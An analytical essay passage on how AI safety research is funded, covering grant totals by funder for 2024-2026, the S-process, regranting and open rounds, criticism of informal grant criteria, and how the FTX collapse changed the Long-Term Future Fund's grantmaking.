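The recent increase is much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Few people expected this, and the funder had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

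Technical research received 27% of the money in 2024 and 45% in 2025, as Coefficient's technical giving more than tripled while the total doubled.

The amount a funder commits in a year also differs from the amount spent that year. Coefficient's 2026 total includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. If they spend it evenly, that comes to about $58 million a year combined. Researchers will therefore spend much of the 2026 money in 2027 and later, so it is too early to tell from their work whether the increase was worthwhile.

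### The other philanthropic funders

Several other funders expect to give much more in 2026. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, Astralis pools money from donors in several countries, and Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academics. Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, lets several donors share a panel of evaluators. The figures are from the November 2026 Bulletin.

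| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Statement by a senior employee |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate from partial announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Plan to give "up to" this much |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100M | Target in a job advert |
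| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private messages |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Mixed |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.9 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, so other funders' judgement is starting to matter more. Some money appears twice because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which then makes its own grants.

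Most of the figures in the 2026 column are plans, which can change quickly. An earlier edition of the Bulletin listed $350 million for Longview and $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund had calculated the Longview figure by doubling the increase in a running total on its website over the first half of the year. It later used Longview's own target instead.

Even published grant totals can differ from what a funder ends up paying. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for that year and found that about $29 million of the $34 million went to AI, with most of the rest going to biosecurity. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), $9.7 million of the total depended on recipients raising matching donations elsewhere, so the fund would pay out less than it had recommended if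 they failed.

### Governments and AI companies

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also adds up government funding. It lists $159 million from the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada and about $20 million each from the US National Science Foundation and Australia. It concludes that governments overtook philanthropists around 2023.

That conclusion is probably wrong. The dataset counts only grants that its compiler could list individually, which total $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $519 million for 2024 and 2025. The five government sums total only about $309 million, and some of the British money seems to pay for the institute itself rather than for grants that outside researchers can apply for.

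The institute's grants to outsiders are smaller. Its Alignment Project has made 60 awards, and UK AISI puts total support at £27 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes grants of up to £1 million and says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Companies and philanthropists also contribute to the project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million, which would be counted twice if it were included in both company funding and government programme funding.

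OpenAI also says that it invests "heavily" in its own safety research, but gives no figure. Outsiders can guess a company's spending by multiplying its number of safety researchers by about twice their salary, to allow for taxes, offices and other costs. Using figures from around 2023, this method gave a total of roughly $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

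This estimate is almost certainly far too low for 2026. Coefficient Giving reports that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. The method also largely leaves out computing power, which can be a major cost. In 2023, OpenAI promised one safety team a fifth of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in 2024. AI companies may now spend more on safety research than all philanthropists combined, though outsiders can't check. If they do, doubling philanthropic giving would increase the field's total spending by less than 50%.

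### One grant as large as a year's budget

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is nearly as large as the $168 million it committed to all its technical, security and fieldbuilding work in 2024. Resolution does technical research, so technical grants are a better comparison. The grant is 3.5 times Coefficient's total technical giving in 2024 and slightly more than the $157 million it divided among over 200 technical grants in 2025. Misjudging this one organisation could waste as much money as misjudging every technical grant Coefficient made in 2025.

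Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient can therefore limit its loss if Resolution struggles to grow. But the base alone is more than twice Coefficient's 2024 technical total, and Resolution starts with no other funder.

The money is also less concentrated on one idea than its size suggests. Resolution plans to work in several related research areas, combining mathematical theory with experiments, and will pass some of the money to researchers elsewhere. It has merged with Timaeus, a research group that Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists among its early successes. Coefficient chose the team and the broad direction but left many choices between projects to Resolution's leaders.

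Grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total almost $300 million. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. By November, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants, almost all of them in 2026. They totaled $9.15 million, less than 6% of the grant to Resolution. Before the recent growth, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million, so a few large grants already accounted for much of the money.

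Grant sizes are heavy-tailed, but this doesn't show that the results are too. A funder may give one team a hundred times as much as another because it expects a hundred times the benefit, or because the team needs expensive computing power.

The size of these grants also makes it hard to separate the decision to spend more from the decision about what to fund. Without the grant to Resolution, Coefficient would have given about a sixth less in 2026, unless it had spent the money elsewhere. The model of a funder working down a ranked list fits small grants better than one this large.

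### How the money divides among agendas

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, sorted the technical grants that Open Philanthropy had published for that year by research agenda. The grants totaled $28 million, and 68% of the money was for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do or how they behave. The rest went to interpretability and other agendas. An obvious criticism of this allocation is that tests can reveal a dangerous model without making it safe.

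Max Nadeau, who worked on these grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that much of the money had indeed gone to evaluations, because the funder had run a special call for proposals on them. He added that the public database didn't yet include all of the year's grants. He defended the choice by arguing that worrying test results could make people more willing to invest in technical solutions. That is plausible but depends on companies or governments acting on the results.

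Coefficient Giving later put its 2024 total for technical grants at $46 million. If that figure covers the same kinds of grants, the October analysis missed $18 million. The true share for evaluations would then be between 41% (if none of the missing money went to them) and about 80% (if all of it did).

Suppose evaluations deserved 20% of the money. In the logarithmic model of agendas, with everything else treated as one well-divided agenda, giving them 41% would waste about a tenth of the budget, while giving them 80% would waste more than half. The published records aren't enough to distinguish a modest mistake from a very expensive one, even with an agreed figure for what evaluations deserve.

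Open Philanthropy's next large call for technical proposals, *Request for Proposals* (2025), was much broader. It covered 21 research areas in five groups, and Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. It ran alongside a separate call for better tests of what models can do.

| Group | Areas | Favoured | High bar |
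|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending models | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as deception | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models transparent | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust based on theory | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Four of the eight favoured areas were in the first group, where researchers try to break a model's safety measures and then improve them. Interpretability had the most areas, but only one was favoured, and it was about practical uses. Open Philanthropy noted that interpretability had so far rarely outperformed methods that don't look inside the model.

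The funder's document set a high bar for entirely new approaches to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and for conceptual work on AI risk. But it also said there was an important possibility that no existing approach would be enough for such systems. A high bar could make sense if most such proposals are weak or hard to judge, but it also makes the funder more likely to reject the rare strong one.

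Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not an objective ranking. With a budget this large, the interests of a few staff members can influence what a whole field works on. However, the list shows only what the funder hoped to support, and the $157 million it gave to technical safety in 2025 may have been divided quite differently.

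*A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a newer breakdown of grants from many funders up to June 2026. Fieldbuilding is the largest category, at $326 million of the roughly $764 million listed. Interpretability gets only about $1 million, which the post contrasts with the large number of papers on the subject.

The interpretability figure understates total funding. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy granted $2.6 million for interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which is more than the dataset records for the entire agenda. The figure also leaves out interpretability research funded by AI companies in-house. The fieldbuilding figure overstates funding because it includes large government programmes that also pay for research.

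Better labelling would only partly clarify which research the money funds. Almost every entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table is for general support of an organisation or team. FAR.AI, for instance, works on several agendas, and the table doesn't show how it divided its $919,000 among them. A general support grant leaves that choice to the recipient, so the funder may not know the split either.

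### What the records leave out

The most serious omission is grants that funders have made but not yet published. At the start of November 2026, Coefficient Giving's two public lists showed $287 million for that year, less than it had committed in August alone. The grant to Resolution was missing more than three months after its announcement, and so was the one to Redwood. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. Anyone who uses these lists to compare agendas may miss the most important grants.

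Public grant records rarely show rejected applications. One exception is a funding round by grantmaking.ai, a project of Manifund, which received 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6%. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight from more than 100 in its first round. Both funds are very small. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, finds most of its grants through its own research, so it has no comparable acceptance rate. The model of choosing from a pool of projects therefore has no obvious number to use for it.

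Grant records rarely include results. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* is unusually open, listing 331 grants by individual regrantors with their reasons, so readers can later check whether those reasons held up. But the grants total only $5.1 million, about 0.5 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, and the reasons don't show what the grants achieved.

The records also don't show whether a project needed the money. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that outsiders can't see a project's finances, so a fully funded project looks the same as one that will close within months without another $30,000. Without this information, nobody can estimate a grant's counterfactual impact.

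Matching pledges are meant to address this by paying only when someone else gives too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, of which $719,000 was in matching pledges. If other donors then gave, some may have been responding to the pledge and others may have planned to give anyway, but the payments would look the same either way.

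## How funders choose projects

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from funders that look for projects themselves or invite proposals on topics they have chosen. The funders that Manifund lists as open to general applications expect to give only about 8% of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals people email to it. The smaller, open funders have explained their methods in the most detail, so the best-documented methods apply to only a small part of the money.

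### One investigator and one signature

Coefficient Giving finds most of its projects itself, and a typical grant needs only an investigator and one other person's approval. In the fastest example it describes, it approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The grant went to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

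A strong but unusual proposal is more likely to be funded when fewer people have to approve it. Suppose each approver independently has a 70% chance of accepting a strong proposal and a 30% chance of accepting a weak one. If two people must agree, 49% of the strong proposals and 9% of the weak ones get through. If four must agree, 24% and 0.8% do. Requiring four approvals blocks nearly all the weak proposals, but it also blocks about half of the strong ones that two people would have approved. In practice, colleagues who talk to each other and read the same things tend to agree, so extra approvals block fewer proposals of both kinds than this example suggests.

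Twelve days is enough to confirm that Tsimerman is an outstanding mathematician, but probably not to find out whether other mathematicians will leave their own problems to join him, or whether their results will make AI systems safer. Coefficient Giving calls the $10 million an initial grant, so it can decide later whether to give more. That protection is weaker for its largest grants, which commit tens of millions of dollars from the start.

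Funders can't choose a project through an application process if nobody has proposed it, so in September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. The call lists initiatives that the funder wants to exist and offers from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow. Software rejects submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that look AI-generated. Coefficient Giving's staff also encourage existing grantees to propose bigger budgets, as they did with Redwood Research and Epoch AI.

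A funder searching this way can miss gaps that its own view of the field leaves out. A grantmaker who has suggested a plan, or persuaded a grantee to triple it, may also find it hard to judge that plan impartially a month later. To avoid a different conflict of interest, Coefficient Giving by default donates the shares it gets from investing in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so its policy grants can't increase the value of its own holdings.

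### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Part-time evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications. For each applicant, a recommender states how valuable the first dollar would be and how that value falls as the applicant receives more, until further money is worth nothing. The recommenders then discuss their differences and revise their numbers. The funder likewise states how much they value letting each recommender direct the next dollar.

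An algorithm then hands out the budget in small steps. At each step it picks the recommender the funder values most at that point, and gives the money to the applicant that recommender values most. It then updates all the values and repeats. In the 2025 round, Survival and Flourishing Fund staff also let the funder make some final adjustments.

In a small example, two recommenders, Ann and Ben, have $60,000 to divide among applicants A, B and C. The funder trusts them equally, so they take turns. The table shows how much each recommender values each applicant's next $10,000. Ann sees no value in funding C, and Ben sees none in funding B.

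| Applicant has already received | Ann on A | Ann on B | Ben on A | Ben on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| $10,000 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| $20,000 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| $30,000 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Ann goes first and gives $10,000 to A. Ben now values A's next $10,000 at 7, which is more than the 6 he assigns to C, so he also gives to A. That lowers Ann's value for A to 6, so she gives to B, which she values at 7. Ben gives to C. Ann then gives to A, and Ben gives to C again. A ends up with $30,000, C with $20,000 and B with $10,000. If Ben had gone first, B would have received $20,000 and C $10,000. The order matters much less when the steps are small, and the real algorithm has used steps of about $1,000.

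B and C both get money even though one of the two recommenders sees no value in them. An applicant needs only one enthusiastic recommender, so the S-process is good at funding unusual projects that most recommenders wouldn't support. For the same reason, one recommender's mistake is enough to get a weak or harmful project funded, unless the others can persuade that recommender to change their mind.

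The 2025 results are consistent with this. The fund divided its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three each, Freedom and Fairness. Of the 88 recommended grants, 30 got all their money from a single track. PIBBSS, a research organisation, received about $1 million from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. These figures make the disagreement between tracks look larger than it was, because once one group has funded an organisation generously, the others see less value in adding to it, as Ann did after Ben gave to A.

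Recommenders also have a reason to understate how much they like a popular applicant. Suppose Ann pretends that A is worthless. Ben then funds A while Ann spends all her turns on B, so A gets $20,000, B gets $30,000 and C gets $10,000. By Ann's real values, that is worth 33, compared with 31 if she is honest. Discussion among the recommenders makes pretending harder, since Ann would have to defend a score of zero for a project she admires. Recommenders would also find it hard to predict who else will fund an applicant when there are a dozen recommenders and hundreds of applicants.

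The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, to give widely supported projects more weight. It uses the average of everyone's values, so its money is less exposed to one person's bad judgement but also less likely to reach an idea that only one person understands. If it controlled the whole $60,000 in the example, A would get $40,000 and the others $10,000 each. It was already part of the process in 2024, according to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In 2025 it supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 that the fund recommended for FAR.AI.

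The planned budgets have been poor guides to who directs the money. The fund expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million in 2025, but its three recommenders directed $14 million. Only about $1.1 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom alone, because recommenders looked at all the applications. In 2026 the fund again expected $2–4 million, but the track's recommendations came to $31 million, half of the Main Round. A funder that defers to recommenders this way can end up depending on very few people.

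### Fast money before the round

A full S-process round takes months, so applicants who can't wait can seek a Speculation Grant. About 40 people called Speculators can approve these grants, each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Their budgets total about $20 million, five times as much as when the programme began. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. Over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, so convincing a Speculator is in practice the main way to get an application evaluated.

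This reduces the harm from delay and saves recommenders from reading hundreds of weak applications. But a strong project that appeals to none of the Speculators will probably never reach the recommenders.

In 2025 the recommenders judged that seven organisations should have received less than the Speculators had already given them. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000, but the final recommendation was $85,000. The differences total $0.59 million, a small amount compared with the $34 million round. But the published table includes only organisations that the recommenders wanted to fund, so it can't show how often they recommended nothing for an organisation that a Speculator had chosen.

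### What went wrong in 2026

The 2026 round was the first with two funders, and it had much more money than expected. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the process, wrote that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not get their money through the company.

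Part of the trouble concerned a panel of nine outside organisations that the company formed in 2026 and asked for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. The company now says that the panel never had the power to approve or veto grants and that earlier messages described it wrongly. Three of the four members it has named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received recommendations in the 2025 round. They compete for money with the organisations they are judging, though their advice may well be honest.

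The company also says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. After announcing the 2026 results, the fund withdrew one researcher's grant because of public statements that it found objectionable. This kind of check can stop a grant that would damage the field's reputation. But it also lets the organisers overrule the enthusiasts whom the S-process is meant to empower, and the published list of grants doesn't show which recommended projects lost their funding.

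Lightcone Commons, a successor that is already running, uses a streamlined version of the same method and opens it to more funders. When two funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total giving in that round. If one is giving $9 million and the other $1 million, they pay $90,000 and $10,000 towards a $100,000 project. This reduces the incentive to wait for somebody else to pay. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that haven't applied.

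Funders on Lightcone Commons can read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, which makes it easier to spot a poor argument. Evaluators earn 2% of the funding that funders assign to them. If the first round gives out the expected $45 million, its fifteen evaluators will share about $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. Good pay should attract better evaluators, but tying it to funders' decisions also rewards evaluators for persuading funders before anyone can tell whether they were right.

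### Averaging scores in a committee

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, chose projects by averaging its managers' scores. An average varies less than a single score. If one manager's score is typically off by 2 points, the average of four independent scores is typically off by 1.

Averaging scores lets one sceptic block a project that others love. An application scored 5, 5 and −2 by three managers would average 2.7, just below the 2.9 that the fund required in August 2023, while one with three scores of 3 would pass. The S-process would probably fund the first application, and might give little to the second if every recommender preferred another project. Which result is better depends on what the sceptic has noticed. A score of −2 means that the manager thinks the project would do harm, and averaging at least gives that warning some weight.

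The fund didn't require every manager to score every application, so the outcome could depend on which managers chose to score it. Managers with strong feelings about a project were perhaps the most likely to do so. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time head and two part-time advisers. The outgoing managers said the original fund closed partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. This suggests that the fund's host, as well as the managers' scores, had limited which projects received grants.

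### Letting individuals decide

Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, gives individuals called regrantors a budget and lets them decide independently which projects to fund. Applicants post proposals, a regrantor can fund one within days, and anyone can read the discussion. Between January and the start of November 2026, about 167 projects received $7 million through the platform. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, also leads the Falcon Fund, which mostly offers $25,000 to $150,000 per project and aims to decide in about a week.

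A regrantor can act on knowledge that would be hard to explain to a committee, such as what they learned from watching a young researcher work through a difficult problem. If one regrantor turns an applicant down, the applicant can also try another. Suppose a strong but odd project has a 20% chance of convincing any one regrantor. If ten consider it independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 89%.

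But the same arithmetic helps bad projects get funded. A project with only a 5% chance of convincing each regrantor has a 40% chance of finding a backer among ten. This matters little if the project just wastes $30,000, but a great deal if it is dangerous, because the most optimistic regrantor can fund it even if the other nine would refuse. Regrantors are also most likely to fund people they know, and a public explanation helps others notice favouritism only after the money has been paid out.

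Lightcone Commons gives some invited people a budget for immediate grants, which they decide on individually. If the next round's evaluators also want to fund a project that received one of these grants, the first money they allocate to it pays back the original grant.

### Open public rounds

The most open procedure so far is a $1 million round that the donor Anton Makiievskyi funded in the summer of 2026. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, invited anyone working to reduce existential risk from AI to apply for $5,000 to $50,000, including people without a legal organisation. Most of each application was public. The reviewers who chose the grants were Abramovitch, Gavin Leech of Arb Research and Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best public commenters to allocate.

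The call drew 581 applications in about a month. The organisers screened out 143, the reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, an average of about $30,000 each. If all 33 came from the endorsed group, 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. Funding those at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million more. In this round at least, there was too little money to fund all the projects the reviewers liked. This supports bigger budgets, although reviewers give up nothing by endorsing a project, and an endorsement may be a lower standard than a decision to fund.

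An open call can find people no grantmaker has met, but reviewers must read many applications, in this case about 20 a day between three people. With that workload, they may rely on familiar names or on the first comment they read. One reader of the announcement suggested collecting reviewers' first opinions privately and comparing them with their opinions after discussion. Brooks replied that the organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. The three reviewers could therefore influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged independently.

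The organisers had hoped to give out about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on 14 August, they wrote that they had many ideas but that plans would take time to finalise. By November they had not announced a second round.

Applicants also get fewer independent chances than there are funders, because the same person may raise the same objection at more than one of them. Abramovitch reviewed for grantmaking.ai and runs the Falcon Fund. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and now evaluate for Lightcone Commons. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates for Lightcone Commons.

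### A government programme with private money

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project combines public and private money. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Researchers compete for the money through one process instead of applying to each backer separately.

Pooling money saves work for everyone and gives smaller backers access to the institute's technical knowledge. However, it replaces several independent decisions with one, so a proposal that the institute wrongly rejects can't get any money from the pool. The backers don't publish how much each gave, so outsiders can't see how much of the pool comes from the companies whose systems the research is about.

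Fixed timetables also make rejection more serious. No similar programme is likely in 2026, so a researcher who had a good idea after the deadline can't simply apply again. AI Forge, in the United States, is also open only to American universities. That rule makes it easier to hold grantees to account, but it excludes independent researchers and nonprofit laboratories, where a good deal of AI safety work began.

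### The complaint about informal criteria

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group accused several major AI safety funders of relying on intuition. His group had closed after they declined to support it. He had worked for years on American homelessness grants, where federal law required written scoring rules. For example, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the qualities that couldn't be counted, and everybody could see the results. The AI safety funders sent him rejections without scores, so he could not tell what standard his group had failed to meet.

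He also looked up the work histories of AI safety grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found none who had previously made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism, the movement of evidence-minded donors from which most of these funders came. He argued that people with the same background would share biases, and that former researchers would be too inclined to fund research.

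One grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-run fund used formal criteria, and said that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another grantmaker warned that applicants would chase whatever the funder counted. For example, if meetings with congressional staff earned points, groups would hold hundreds of useless meetings. A third had once hoped to compare projects by how much each reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations, such as an applicant's track record and awareness of risks, but weighed them as a whole without assigning points.

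Public agencies and many foundations use formal criteria, so the claim that no good fund does is wrong. The other replies are stronger. A homelessness agency knows that more clean beds are better, but nobody knows how many points a new interpretability method should earn. The critic also argued that grantmakers get almost no feedback on which grants worked. If so, they also lack the evidence to choose good criteria and weights. A rubric would make decisions more consistent, but poorly chosen criteria or weights could lead to the same mistakes each time.

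Written scores would still be useful as a record. A funder that writes down why it expects a project to succeed can check those reasons later. The critic asked only that funders explain their decision when they overrode the totals, which seems a modest request for a funder giving away hundreds of millions of dollars.

His complaint was mostly about policy grants, and he had a personal stake in it. The survey of careers is also becoming dated, and it left out Schmidt Sciences, a general science foundation. The head of its AI safety programme moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, so at least one of the new large funders has hired from outside the usual circle.

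### Could outsiders check a funder's accuracy?

To measure selection accuracy, an outsider would need the scores or forecasts a funder made before its decisions, for both rejected and funded applications. No large AI safety funder publishes these. Longview says its recommendations to donors include numerical predictions, but it doesn't publish them. Lightcone Commons keeps records to help funders, rather than the public, judge its evaluators. In 2022, Open Philanthropy published summary figures on the accuracy of its staff's forecasts across all its causes, but these are not enough to test its choices in AI safety.

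The Survival and Flourishing Fund discloses more about its decisions than most funders. Its tables show how much each track recommended for every funded organisation, though not the values that produced those amounts. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* also lists what the process would have funded with another $5 million. Funders almost never name these marginal grants. In a few years, someone could compare the organisations on that list with those that narrowly made it into the round.

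Manifund and grantmaking.ai come closest to showing rejected work, because proposals on both are largely public whether or not anyone funds them. The 58 or so projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but didn't fund would make a particularly good comparison with the 33 winners, if the organisers released the reviewers' scores. According to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*, grantees have to post public updates every quarter, but somebody would have to contact the rejected applicants to learn what became of their projects.

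## What happened when AI safety budgets shrank and grew

Since 2022, AI safety funders have had to decide which projects to drop when their budgets shrank and find more projects when their budgets grew. These episodes are the closest thing the field has to an experiment in changing the level of funding.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major donor to AI safety and pandemic prevention through the Future Fund. Many of the fund's grantees had planned around money that never arrived or that they had to give back.

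In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024), who led Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future giving to reduce global catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Because it assumes by default that returns are logarithmic, it concluded that the next dollar had become more than twice as valuable. It calculated this from the assumption, and nobody had observed any project becoming twice as useful. Much of the lost money had also existed only as a forecast, which Berger admitted was very wrong.

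Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar for this work. In the FTX period it had helped buy Wytham Abbey, a conference venue in Oxford, partly because money seemed plentiful. Berger wrote that the purchase would not have met the new bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell. He thought some past grants should look worse when a funder's expected funding halves, and that if none do, the funder had been spending too cautiously. This example suggests that cutting a field's marginal spending doesn't always reduce its research.

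Apart from the collapse of FTX, funding was also hit by a fall of about half in Open Philanthropy's available assets during 2022. This was largely because Meta's share price dropped. The assets then recovered about half of the loss.

### A small fund runs short

The Long-Term Future Fund published much more detail about what it cut. It raised its bar at the end of 2022 because the field as a whole had less money. In *April 2023*, their report on the fund's grants since January 2022, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022.

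By July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million left, about a month's spending, and its managers had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that cleared the new bar. If applications had been as good as before, the fund would have funded only about 43% of what it did in early 2022.

In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), two of the fund's managers, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, wrote that they wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, including $6 million for grants. They expected $700,000 in donations, which Open Philanthropy would match two to one, leaving them $4.1 million short. They blamed the shortfall on the FTX crash and losses in technology shares and cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy had also replaced its guaranteed support, about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, with the matching offer.

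Two weeks after the appeal, the fund had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for that period. But EA Funds, which ran the fund, said in an update that Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other grants in the same portfolio. The field as a whole therefore probably gained $1.1 million at most.

### Half the acceptance rate

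The fund's next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers May 2023 to March 2024. The table compares the two periods, with monthly figures and averages calculated from the reports' totals. A desk rejection is a rejection without a full evaluation.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money recommended per month | $810,000 | $570,000 |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
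| Average grant paid | $37,000 | $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate with desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The acceptance rate fell by about half, but the money fell by only 30%. Part of the difference may come from how the fund counted applications. Bergal and colleagues reported an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 over the first period. The fund paid 327 grants in that period, 28% of the applications. The reported acceptance rate was higher, at 37.4%, perhaps because it leaves out withdrawn or undecided applications. The same calculation gives 17% for the second period, so by this measure the rate fell by about two-fifths, much closer to the fall in money.

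The fund received about 75 applications a month in both periods, and the average grant hardly changed. The fund adjusted by supporting fewer people. One of its managers, Oliver Habryka, had considered paying much lower stipends, which would have let the fund support more people but driven away some talented ones.

### What the last dollars would have bought

The Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 list of fictional grants also shows how much work fell just short of its funding threshold. With a threshold of 2.0 points, the fund would have had about $7.5 million of projects to fund over six months. Raising the threshold to 2.5 points would have cut that by a third, to about $5 million.

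The projects lost between those two thresholds included a $10,000 project management workshop and an $85,000 grant for a computer scientist to move into agent foundations. The computer scientist had already received money to learn about machine learning safety but had not produced substantial results. When the threshold rose again, to 2.9, the fund began to lose projects such as a $75,000 collaboration on safety evaluations between a gifted recent graduate and a senior researcher. The projects lost in the second cut seem more valuable than those lost in the first.

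Habryka's comments in the fundraising appeal fit this pattern. He thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure how valuable funding beyond about $2 million would be. Many of the blocked applications came from people who had just finished the MATS training programme and wanted to continue their research. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of applications he had reviewed. Both were helping to raise money, although Habryka also admitted he had reservations about the fund.

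The fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023. By spring 2024 it had fallen back to roughly its early 2023 level, and Zhang and colleagues told donors that projects the fund had narrowly rejected a few months earlier would now narrowly pass.

The Long-Term Future Fund later listed example projects from just above and just below its funding bar. They included $65,000 for three people to build a test of whether language models pursue goals, and $6,000 for an engineer to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. One reader complained that the list didn't say which projects had been accepted. The descriptions do make it hard to tell, which supports the fund's claim that a little more money would buy work of similar or slightly lower quality.

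The lists are less useful for judging a large budget change. The managers scored applications mainly to decide which side of the threshold they fell on, and took less care over those that were clearly good or clearly bad. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of how much better the best projects were than the marginal ones.

### The fund closes with money left

The Long-Term Future Fund still had about $2.8 million when it closed in August 2026, according to Manifund. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers had found other work that seemed more valuable than making grants. Other funders had also set up large programmes for the kinds of project it once supported almost alone. The old managers would direct the spending of up to three-quarters of the balance, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest would help start the Transformative AI Fund.

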